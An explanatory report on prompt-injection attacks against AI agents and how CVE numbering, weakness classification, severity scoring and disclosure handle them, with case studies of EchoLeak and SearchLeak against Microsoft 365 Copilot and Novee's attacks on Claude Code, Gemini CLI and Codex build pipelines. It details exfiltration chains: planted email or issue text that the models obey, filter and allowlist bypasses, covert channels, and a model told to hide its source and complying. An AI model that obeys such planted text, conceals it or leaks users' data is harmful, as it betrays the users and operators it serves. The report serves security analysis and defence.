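# Attacks on how AI agents interpret language: classification, severity scoring and disclosure

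## Prompt injection and how software vulnerabilities are normally handled

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. An attacker writes text that reaches the model, and the model follows it instead of, or in addition to, doing what its user or operator wanted. The attacker needs no password or access to the program's code. When language models only answered questions in a chat window, the usual result was an embarrassing or forbidden answer. Developers have since connected models to mailboxes, file systems, web browsers and company databases, so the same attack can now send a message, delete a file or give private records to a stranger. Prompt injection is the main kind of natural-language attack, which is any attack that works through how a model interprets text.

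The software industry already has public systems for handling security flaws. One programme numbers them, a catalogue sorts them by type, a scale rates their severity, and conventions guide when to publish them. These were developed for mistakes in code, which a programmer can find and correct. Prompt injection exploits how a model processes language, so it is not obvious how well these systems apply.

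### Agents, harnesses and the single stream of text

A language model takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as mail, files, a browser or a command line. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. Engineers commonly call the software around the model the harness. The harness grants the tools, checks permissions and carries out the actions. The model still only produces text, and an email is sent when the harness finds a request for it in that text and acts on it.

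Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also defines an agent as keeping state from one turn to the next and pursuing a goal through a sequence of actions. Both properties affect security. A series of steps can cause harm even when the agent had permission to take each one, so no single step looks wrong. Text that gets into an agent's long-term memory can also take effect weeks later, in an unrelated session. Chu considers a plain model without memory or tools easier to protect, because input and output filters can cover it. NIST is less confident in filters, since attackers can fool those too, and a filter built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

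Each time the harness calls the model, it joins everything the model will work from into one sequence of text, which the model then continues. The sequence includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, and any outside material the task calls for, such as a web page, a document, the contents of a mailbox or the output of a tool.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting tags around untrusted passages, telling the model to ignore commands inside them, and training models to give some sources of instruction priority over others. But the tags are themselves text in the same sequence, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training. NIST lists these measures as mitigations and concludes that the current ones "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques". It attributes the problem to generative models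 combining the data channel and the instruction channel. Anyone who can get data into the model's input can therefore try to give it instructions.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a hypothetical case, an office worker uses an assistant that can read her mailbox and send messages for her. She asks it to summarise the overnight mail. The harness fetches six messages and places their full text after the system prompt and her request. Five are ordinary. The sixth, from a stranger, contains a note about a delivery, followed by instructions for any assistant processing the mail to send recent invoices to an outside address. The model writes the summary and also outputs a request to forward the invoices. The harness checks whether the assistant may send mail and, because the user allowed this during setup, sends the invoices. She reads an accurate summary and does not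 notice that the invoices were sent.

Nobody broke into the mailbox, and the harness correctly enforced its only rule. But it did not check where the instruction to forward had come from, or whether a request for a summary could justify sending anything.

The invented case is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the application directly and controls only content that the model will later process. According to NIST, the victim is often the user, whereas in other attacks on models the user is the attacker. NIST lists similar techniques that researchers have theorised or demonstrated, including making an email assistant forward mail to an attacker's inbox, and a self-spreading version in which the assistant sends the malicious message to everyone in the user's contact list.

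In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A shop's chat assistant might have a system prompt that limits discounts, and a customer might type instructions meant to override that limit. The model receives the operator's and the customer's text in one sequence, and the attack succeeds if it gives the customer's instructions precedence. If the assistant has tools, the customer may also be able to get it to use them on the operator's own systems. NIST gives the example of a user who gets an agent to run commands on the database behind it.

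Jailbreaking also usually starts with the user, but the aim is to get a model to produce something its developer has restricted, such as instructions for making a weapon. It can happen in a plain chat window that involves no operator secrets or third-party data. As NIST notes, an attacker can also put a jailbreak in a planted document so that the model follows the attacker's text instead of its system prompt. That attack is an indirect prompt injection that uses a jailbreak.

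The bodies that define prompt injection and jailbreaking have not distinguished them consistently. An early version of *LLM01*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of risks, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. The later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a January 2024 blog post, Willison complained that NIST's previous edition had also classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection. NIST's 2025 edition places both under a wider heading, direct prompting attacks.

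The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters in practice because different organizations handle them. OWASP holds that preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to a model's training and safety mechanisms, which is work for the model's developer. In the case of the planted email, the company that built the harness could have made the assistant ask before sending anything. A security team that uses one name for both problems may send a report to people who cannot act on it.

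OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection ranks first for the third year in a row, but would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare for other reasons or went unrecorded, and public records are not enough to tell these possibilities apart. The edition defines prompt injection broadly, as any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including accidents by honest users. Vulnerability handling deals with the narrower case in which someone can exploit the behaviour.

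### The ordinary life of a vulnerability

SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection is one of the oldest flaws of the web. Suppose a web shop runs on a commercial package that thousands of merchants install. The package's search page builds its database query by pasting the visitor's words into a template. A visitor who types fragments of SQL instead of a product name can change the query and read other customers' orders.

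A security researcher finds this on her own test copy of version 4.2. She privately sends the vendor's security team a report that names the version, the page and the steps that produce the result. This begins coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, so that customers can protect themselves at about the time attackers learn the details. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) prescribe no disclosure policy but list the common elements of one, including notice to the supplier, an embargo while the supplier works on a fix, an agreed date and a published advisory. If the vendor stalls, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, which mediates between finders and vendors. Infosec Institute's *How to reserve a CVE* suggests CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University.

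The vendor's team repeats the researcher's steps, sees the same orders appear on the screen and accepts the report. The flaw now needs a CVE identifier. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public programme that gives each known vulnerability an identifier and a record, so that vendors, makers of scanning tools and merchants can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign the identifiers. Many of them are vendors, and a vendor that is a CNA normally gets the first chance to number flaws in its own products. If the maker of the shop package is not a CNA, it can apply to MITRE, a US non-profit that acts as a CNA of last resort. The researcher may apply herself if the vendor is unwilling or does not answer. At this stage the CNA only reserves the number. In the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States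 and Tags*, board members discuss the three states of a record: "reserved", "published" and "rejected".

Whoever writes the record must also give the type or cause of the flaw, and the programme recommends taking it from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of weakness types. A weakness is a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The shop's flaw goes under CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection. Vendors can use this label to count how many of their flaws share a cause, and makers of code-checking tools can use it to decide what to look for, though it is of little use to the merchant.

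The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach it and how much it exposes. The vendor usually calculates the score, and others may publish their own. A vulnerability can receive an identifier without a score. MITRE asks applicants for the problem type, vendor, product, version, description and a reference, and treats CVSS information as helpful but optional. The score matters most to the people who install updates, who may have hundreds waiting and must choose which to install first.

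Meanwhile one of the vendor's developers rewrites the search page to send the query and the visitor's words to the database separately, so the database no longer treats the words as part of the command. The researcher's steps now produce an empty list of products. The vendor releases the change as version 4.2.1 and, on the agreed day, publishes an advisory that names the flaw, the affected versions, the fixed version and the CVE identifier. The CVE Program requires a vendor that is a CNA to post such notices where anyone can read them without logging in. The CNA should publish the full record within 24 hours of making the identifier public, and must do so within 72.

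The merchant, or the firm that hosts the merchant's site, takes the last step. A scanner compares the installed version with the record and raises an alert, and an administrator installs 4.2.1, which resolves the issue for that shop.

### What this route takes for granted

This process works because the flaw is in particular versions of a named product. Every CVE record must identify at least one affected product, and the CVE Program advises against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in software that was never publicly available. If a merchant had written the search page for his own site, the researcher would have told him, he would have fixed it, and there would probably be no CVE record. Online services fit this process less well because their customers install nothing and have no version to check. The CVE Program has a tag for services that only the vendor hosts, which the vendor updates on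 its own machines.

The fault is also reproducible. The same input to the same version gives the same result on the researcher's machine and the vendor's, so the vendor could confirm that the report was true and, later, that the patch had worked.

One party is responsible for the flaw, even when it lies in a component that someone else made. Suppose the error had been in a database library that the shop package used. The package's vendor, if it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), would have to notify the library's maker. If that maker is also a CNA, the vendor would have to give it the first chance to assign the flaw a CVE identifier. Responsibility would pass to the library's maker, which can change the faulty code.

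Software vulnerabilities are normally fixed with a patch, which removes the flaw, whereas a mitigation lowers the chance or the damage of an attack and leaves the cause in place. The CVE Program allows for missing and incomplete fixes. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign a CVE ID to a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists, and may treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability. The process is less flexible for the merchant, because an administrator who compares version numbers relies on some version ending the problem.

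The email assistant case does not fit this process as well. One company may have trained the model, a second built the harness and a third supplied the mailbox, while the harmful text came from a stranger. The same planted message may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because a model's output can vary between runs. One question is whether such attacks are a distinct class of vulnerability that code changes cannot fix, or an old kind of flaw in a new setting. Another is how the naming, classification, scoring and disclosure of software flaws would have to change to handle them.

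## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Employees ask it to summarise their mail or find documents about a project, and it answers from their company's own records. On 11 June 2025 the AI security start-up Aim Security published a method, which it named EchoLeak, by which a stranger could extract those records by sending one email. Microsoft had already fixed the problem on its own servers, and it published a record of it the same day as CVE-2025-32711.

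Unlike the assistant in the hypothetical case above, which could email the invoices to the attacker, Copilot could not send mail on its own. Aim's researchers had to get the model to follow a stranger's instructions and then find another way to get the data out.

Ravia (2025), who helped find the vulnerability, gives the main technical account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. About two months later, Reddy and Gujral (2025) published an academic case study, *EchoLeak*. They worked only from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper does not independently confirm how it worked. It is more useful for its comparison of each step of the attack with the defences that might have stopped it.

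### From report to publication

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the company's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then discovered related problems in May. Aim held back its research until Microsoft had finished fixing the flaw.

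Microsoft, a CVE Numbering Authority, assigned the identifier itself. It reserved the identifier on 9 April, according to the copy of the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), and published the record on 11 June.

Gruss described the five months this took as "on the (very) high side". He attributed part of the delay to the problem's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. The five months run from report to publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May, so the repair itself took about a month less.

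Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation in the CVE record on 14 June. Aim also knew of no affected customers, but Ravia attributes the firm statement that there were none to Microsoft. Microsoft runs the service, so it is best placed to know. A victim would have had little evidence of an attack, because according to Reddy and Gujral the only visible trace would have looked like a broken link or image.

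### The chain, control by control

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, it searches the mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history that the employee can open, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input along with the question. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, and Copilot had no rule that kept outside mail out of answers about internal business.

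The attacker's email therefore had to look relevant to something the employee would ask. Aim's researchers wrote it to match many common office topics so that the search would be more likely to find it. They call the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything, though the victim still has to ask Copilot a question that brings the email up.

Microsoft had placed classifiers in front of the model to detect and block planted instructions. The email got past them because its instructions read like an ordinary request to the human recipient. Ravia considers such text inherently difficult, though not impossible, to catch, and adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training a classifier.

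Once the email was in the model's input, the model followed its instructions and picked out sensitive material from the rest of the input, including documents, earlier messages and the chat itself. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", which Ravia defines as instructions from an untrusted source making the model attend to trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open files on its behalf.

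**Link filtering.** The model could now write the stolen data into its answer, but only the employee would see that answer. An attacker can get data out by having it included in a link's web address, because the owner of the linked site can read the address when someone follows the link. To prevent this, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. However, Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the page converts into formatted text, and the filter did not recognise every way of writing a link in Markdown.

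A user has to click a link, but a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page. Copilot's filter also covered images but had the same gap, so an image address containing the data could reach the employee's browser, which would request it automatically.

Another barrier was Copilot's content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load material for a web page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft domains were, so the researchers looked for a service on one of them that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did this, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did so without an invitation. The browser sent a request containing the data to Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed it to the attacker.

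Copilot normally shows its sources, which could have exposed the email. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and the model complied.

### Web flaws and the model's own part

Ravia describes the chain as a mixture of traditional vulnerabilities and an AI vulnerability "at its core". The traditional ones are the gaps in link and image handling and the Teams relay. Any website that displays formatted text from strangers can have a filter that misses a valid notation. The relay is a case of server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make a request for them. Reddy and Gujral classify it that way, using OWASP's list of ordinary web risks. A programmer can fix such flaws by making the filter recognise every notation or by restricting which addresses the Teams service will fetch, and can then test the fix.

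The model followed the email's instructions because of the mixing of data and instructions that NIST describes. The email was not malformed, and the harness delivered it to the model as designed, so programmers had no comparable mistake to correct.

The classifier is harder to categorise. Microsoft can retrain and redeploy it like ordinary software, and a new version might well catch Aim's email. But the classifier has to recognise a kind of meaning, so a reworded email could still get through.

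Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried to block the attack at several points and failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". This explains only part of the chain. The link filter and the list of trusted domains behaved predictably, but they had gaps that a reviewer could have found without knowing anything about language models. The data could not have left by this route without those gaps.

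Sources also disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection weaponised to take data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He sees this danger whenever a system has access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way of sending data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Ravia's claim is narrower than Reddy and Gujral's and easier to defend. He accepts that earlier attacks had extracted data, but says they either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or could obtain only certain data.

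### What Microsoft changed

A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had updated its products "to mitigate this issue" and was adding further layers of defence. In the advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft wrote that it had "fully mitigated" the vulnerability. Microsoft did not say in either statement which parts of Copilot it had changed.

Reddy and Gujral mention two changes. Copilot now strips the overlooked style of link, and embedded images, from outside content, which deals with a web flaw. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts, which reduces the model's exposure to strangers' text but may make the assistant ignore useful mail. Neither change makes the model better at telling an outsider's request from its user's. The evidence is limited because the two researchers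 relied on public reports and could not inspect Copilot.

A post by Microsoft's security team the following month explains the company's approach better, although it does not mention EchoLeak. Microsoft (2025) calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of modern language models and divides defences into two groups. Probabilistic defences, such as classifiers and special marking of outside text, lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but acknowledges that detecting injections deterministically is still an unsolved research problem. It therefore designs its products so that a successful injection does not harm customers, mainly by restricting the data a model can reach, blocking known ways to leak data and asking the user to approve risky actions.

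Microsoft likens this to protections against memory errors, which stop attackers from exploiting a bug that is still in the program. Ravia also uses a comparison with memory errors to argue for a more precise vocabulary. He writes that programmers had to identify stack overflows as a type of memory error before they could build a specific protection against them, and he hopes the term "scope violation" will make specific protections possible for AI applications.

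Whether EchoLeak counts as fixed depends on how the flaw is defined. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. By that definition, blocking the route by which data leaked removes the vulnerability, and "fully mitigated" is a fair description. Gruss places the flaw in the design of agents, which process trusted and untrusted data together. He told Goldman that a lasting repair would need either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates the two more clearly. On the public evidence, Microsoft applied controls and did not change the design.

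A chart in the academic study shows a similar division. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict content security policy to stop the automatic leak, but mark it as not applicable to the scope violation. They expect that tagging outside text to separate it from the rest of the input would address the scope violation but not stop the leak. They ran no experiments to test these predictions.

### The same way out, a year later

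Blocking the routes by which data can leave a product protects it only if the vendor finds all of them. In June 2026 Varonis Threat Labs, a security research group, disclosed another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called SearchLeak. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained instructions for Copilot's search. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), while Copilot was still producing its answer, the browser could briefly treat part of it as live page code and send an image request before a safeguard turned that part into harmless text. The request went to Bing's image search, which Copilot's policy permitted, and Bing relayed it to the attacker's domain.

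SearchLeak's instructions arrived in a link that the user opened, whereas EchoLeak's arrived in retrieved mail. In both attacks, a Microsoft service on the trusted list fetched an address for the attacker. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft wrote that year that it responds to a report by protecting against the general class of issue, including variants. SearchLeak indicates that Microsoft had not done so for every service on that list.

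According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Varonis presented the case as an example of AI opening new routes to old bugs and advised companies to check which of their trusted domains can fetch URLs on behalf of others. This check would also have exposed the Teams relay. But it doesn't make the model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text, so a new relay, or a tool that can send messages, would restore the danger.

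### A CVE with nothing to install

Unlike the owner of the web shop, Copilot's customers had nothing to install. Microsoft changed the service on its own servers in May for every customer at once, so after publication attackers could not target customers who were slow to update. But customers had to take Microsoft's word that the repair worked. Ravia wrote that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, though customers can use sensitivity labels to limit which files Copilot draws on and so reduce what a leak could contain.

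Cloud providers began issuing CVEs for cases like this fairly recently. They used to say nothing about flaws they had fixed unless customers needed to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to do anything. The EchoLeak advisory refers to that policy and gives transparency as the record's only purpose. Microsoft tagged the record "exclusively-hosted-service" and entered a dash in place of a version number.

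The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that EchoLeak was added to Microsoft's monthly Patch Tuesday list of fixes for June 2025, although administrators had no patch to apply. In the CVE record, the link to Microsoft's advisory is also labelled "patch".

The record's whole description is one sentence, in which Microsoft calls the flaw "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Ravia counted three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain, but the record omits the link filter, the image handling and the Teams relay. Someone who runs a similar assistant would have to find Aim's article to know what to check.

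Microsoft also changed the weakness type from its first choice, CWE-77 (command injection), to CWE-74, a broader entry for injection, on 20 February 2026, according to a copy of the record's change history (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). As of August 2025, the copy held by INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, still showed CWE-77 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Microsoft did not use CWE-1427, the catalogue's specific entry for prompt injection.

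The full title of CWE-74 describes a failure to neutralise "special elements" in output that another component uses. That fits the link and image flaws quite well, since Copilot should have removed the notation it passed to the browser. It fits the email poorly, because the email was ordinary prose with no special elements.

Microsoft has not applied the broader label consistently. Another information disclosure flaw in Copilot, CVE-2025-59252, still had the command injection label when GCVE recorded an update on 26 February 2026, six days after the EchoLeak change. Microsoft also described SearchLeak as command injection, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. A Copilot record reproduced by the security firm Intruder has a more specific label, CWE-601, for an open redirect, a web flaw that sends visitors on to an untrusted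 site. A researcher counting weakness types across these records would find the redirect correctly classified but could not tell from the labels that EchoLeak began with a model following instructions in an email.

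## Coding agents in build pipelines: repeated patches at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

The planted email in EchoLeak had no effect until an employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, but a stranger can start some coding agents by filing a bug report. In 2026 Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, which sells AI-driven penetration testing, used this opening to attack the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own code. The first press accounts appeared in late July, and Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

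### Agents that strangers can start

Software teams keep their code in a shared store called a repository, often on the website GitHub. When someone changes the code, a build pipeline automatically tests it and may also package and release it. The pipeline runs on a temporary machine called a runner, which often holds secrets, such as access tokens that let it change the repository or use paid services. On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

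Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex are agents that read and write code and run commands. Developers use them at their desks, but each vendor also offers a way to run its agent in a pipeline, where it might read, label and reply to every new issue. Nobody approves each step there, so someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do. The harness then becomes the security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, which includes an interview with Meged.

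Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository, in the vendor's default configuration. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame a customer's mistake. An attacker who altered the code in one of these repositories could also have reached everyone who installed the product.

Novee (2026) describes the same fault in all three products. One component marked something as safe even though an attacker could influence it, and another component with more authority relied on that mark.

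### Claude Code: three reports and three patches

Anthropic had pre-approved a few commands that Claude Code needed for saving its work to a repository. Before running one, the harness ran 23 checks on it for signs of a hidden second command. Meged found a command that passed these checks but that the receiving program interpreted as a request to run other code. Instructions planted in an issue could make the agent run this command. According to Anthropic's analysis, which Novee quotes, this exposed "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets". Anthropic responded by removing most of the agent's command-line access.

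The second finding was a mismatch between two lists in the harness. One named commands that only read files, which Claude Code approved without asking. The other named commands that could read only inside the project folder. Because the lists did not match, the agent could use some of the approved commands to read files elsewhere on the runner. Anthropic replied that this fell outside its threat model (the set of attacks it undertakes to prevent) and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, according to notes on the Black Hat talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. It added that it would be interested in a way to gain privileges or get data out. Meged then showed that a reporting feature could publish what the agent had read, including secrets, and Anthropic closed that outlet.

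The agent could still read the files, so Meged looked for another way to get their contents out. Claude Code normally asks before it fetches a web page, but Anthropic had exempted about 98 sites so that agents could look up documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the public record of the flaw, attributes it to Anthropic's approval of the whole site, including pages an attacker controlled. Requests to those pages changed a public download count, and an attacker could use the changes to recover data from Claude Code. EchoLeak's Teams relay depended on a similar blanket approval.

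The flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. GitHub, acting as the CVE Numbering Authority, published the record on 23 June 2026, and on the same day CISA noted no known exploitation. The record does not name the finder, but *CVE-2026-54316*, an entry in the security firm Wiz's database, credits Novee and lists HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, as the reporting channel.

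Anthropic rated the flaw 6.0, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.1. 송 (2026) notes in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* that the two scores are not directly comparable because they use different versions of CVSS. According to the same article, the first finding, in which an attacker's code ran, has neither a CVE identifier nor a published fixed version.

### Gemini CLI: restrictions that the harness did not apply

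Google published its advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, on 24 April 2026, three months before the press coverage. It credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and scored the advisory 10.0. Google describes two failures in the text, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces.

The first concerned settings files. On a developer's own computer, Gemini CLI loaded settings from a project folder only after the user had marked the folder as trusted. In a pipeline, it automatically treated the folder as trusted, even when the contents came from a stranger's pull request. An attacker could therefore put malicious settings in a pull request and run code on the pipeline's machine.

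The second concerned the list of commands an operator allowed. Pipelines often run Gemini CLI in a mode that approves every tool call, since nobody is there to answer prompts. In that mode the harness did not enforce the list's finer limits, so permission to run one harmless command became permission to run any command. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows that sort issues from the public, but operators who followed that advice did not get the protection they had asked for.

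Meged used this second failure against Google's own repository, which has more than 100,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). Google had tried to keep secrets from the agent by removing them from the part of the system that ran its commands, but they were still readable elsewhere on the same machine. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attacker using an account with no privileges could therefore have obtained the pipeline's secrets and the ability to change the repository by opening one issue.

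Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI applies the command list in automatic mode too, and the tool no longer trusts folders in a pipeline unless the operator says so. Google warned that some existing pipelines would stop loading their settings and that others might fail silently. Unlike the EchoLeak fix, this one depended partly on operators, whom Google told to review every workflow that used the tool.

Google published a CVE record on 24 June, two months after its advisory. The description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) covers only the settings file. INCIBE lists scores of 10.0 under CVSS version 4 and 7.8 under version 3. Google's April advisory also gave a score of 10.0, but under version 3.1 and for both failures.

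### Codex: one run writing instructions for the next

OpenAI used Codex to find duplicate issues in its own repository. The workflow ran Codex twice in one job, and both runs used the same copy of the project files. The first run read an issue written by a stranger, and the second held a token that let it act on GitHub.

At the start of every run, Codex loads a file of standing instructions from the project folder. Text planted in the issue could lead the first run to write that file, and the second run would then load the attacker's words as instructions. OpenAI had put a check between the two runs, but it covered only the first run's answer, not the files left behind. An attacker could therefore have steered the second run, which had more authority than the first and never read the malicious issue.

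OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the files and made the sandbox, which limits what Codex can change, read-only. It also advised users to treat instruction files in a repository as untrusted input and to run Codex as the last step of a job. It did not issue a CVE or a patched version. According to Novee, OpenAI maintained that the sandbox had behaved exactly as documented.

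It is less clear whether OpenAI changed the product its customers run. According to the notes on the talk, OpenAI added the instruction file to the files the sandbox protects. 송 and Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describe only changes to OpenAI's own workflow and documentation. Underhill adds that other organisations with similar multi-step workflows may still be vulnerable, and SC Media also reports that Novee found similar configurations in other repositories. On that evidence, Witts's statement that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities is too strong for Codex.

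### Was injection only the delivery?

Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" in every case, and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness made trust decisions and combined them. Novee sells tests of this kind of software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but readers can check it against the vendors' own records.

They mostly support his account of where the faults were. Anthropic's flaw falls under three weakness types in the CWE catalogue: an overly permissive list, exposure of sensitive information, and a covert channel. Google's advisory lists four: poor input validation, exposure of sensitive information, and two forms of command injection. Neither vendor used the entry for prompt injection. Anthropic stopped automatically approving every page on a site, and Google made its software apply a list that the software had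 been ignoring. Programmers can make and test such changes without knowing how a model will respond to a given sentence.

The word "just" is harder to defend. According to the record for the Hugging Face flaw, exploiting it reliably required an attacker to get untrusted content into the text that Claude Code was working from. Google likewise writes that the ignored command list could lead to an attacker running code "via prompt injection". In these attacks, a stranger could use either flaw only because the model followed planted text, and the harness determined how much damage that could do.

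The settings-file flaw in Gemini CLI needed no prompt injection. Novee's announcement of a second talk, at DEF CON, describes the exploit as deterministic and requiring "no model interaction". The malicious settings took effect before the agent began its first task. Several news reports attach the score of 10.0 to the theft of secrets through a planted issue, but Google's CVE record, which also has a 10.0, covers only the settings file. The only flaw in this section with a maximum score of its own was therefore a conventional mistake about which files to trust, not a natural-language attack.

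Codex fits Meged's account least well. The harness was at fault for letting one run write a file that the next would load as instructions. But the file contained ordinary language, and it did harm only because the model in the second run followed it. OpenAI separated the runs, but it could not fix the file's contents the way a programmer corrects malformed input.

Meged's claim is most useful as advice to focus on limiting what the agent can do. According to notes on the talk, Anthropic's security documentation for its GitHub tool already warns that attackers can get past the filter that cleans incoming text, so those limits have to hold when hostile text gets through.

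### What each patch left in place

Meged also claims that Anthropic's patches showed him where to look next. "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved", he told Help Net Security. Each patch closed the hole he had reported, and the attacks became harder to detect with each round. The last attack needed no direct connection to an attacker's server and left no logs.

Public records confirm only part of this sequence, because only the third Claude Code finding received an identifier. The order of the first two, and Anthropic's reply to the second, come from Meged's account and from people who reported on his talk. According to the CVE record, the blanket approval of Hugging Face goes back to version 0.2.54, so it almost certainly existed before his first report. Anthropic's earlier patches removed easier routes, and he then moved on to this weakness, which the patches had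 not created.

The second and third rounds are the best evidence for his view. Anthropic closed the outlet Meged had used to publish the secrets, but the agent could still read them, so he needed only a new outlet, much as SearchLeak did after EchoLeak.

Three findings by one person do not prove a design problem, since a persistent researcher can find several bugs in any large program, but other people's results make one more plausible. On 1 June RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reported a flaw in the same GitHub tool that could have let an attacker compromise any repository using it, including Anthropic's. He added that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations he described. Four days later Microsoft (2026) reported that the tool could expose a pipeline's secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content. Daelman of Aikido Security had described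 an earlier case of the same pattern in *PromptPwnd*, reporting that Google's own Gemini CLI repository was among those affected and that Google patched it.

Another part of Claude Code later needed repeated patches too. In October, Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reported that Noma Labs had found a way for a malicious file in a code project to read a developer's credentials through the desktop app's preview window. Anthropic blocked the route, the researchers found a way around the block, and Anthropic then released a more comprehensive fix. Because the second attack got past the first fix itself, this case is closer to an ordinary incomplete patch than to Meged's move from one trusted feature to another.

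### Paying for each bypass

Anthropic paid Meged a bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw, in each round. He thinks it was right to pay and says the company treated him well. But he argued that when the same researcher keeps getting through the same part of the design, paying per bypass signals that "we consider this closed" while the underlying exposure remains. Because each bounty covers one specific bug, a vendor can pay generously several times and still treat each report as unrelated to the last.

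The second Claude Code finding shows how this can happen. Anthropic did not consider the ability to read files outside the project a security breach, so Meged had to demonstrate harm. His demonstration relied on the reporting feature, and that is what Anthropic changed. A demonstration like this uses one particular outlet, and a vendor that fixes only that outlet may leave the rest of the attack chain usable. Asking for proof of harm is still reasonable, because vendors would otherwise receive many reports of behaviour that is merely odd.

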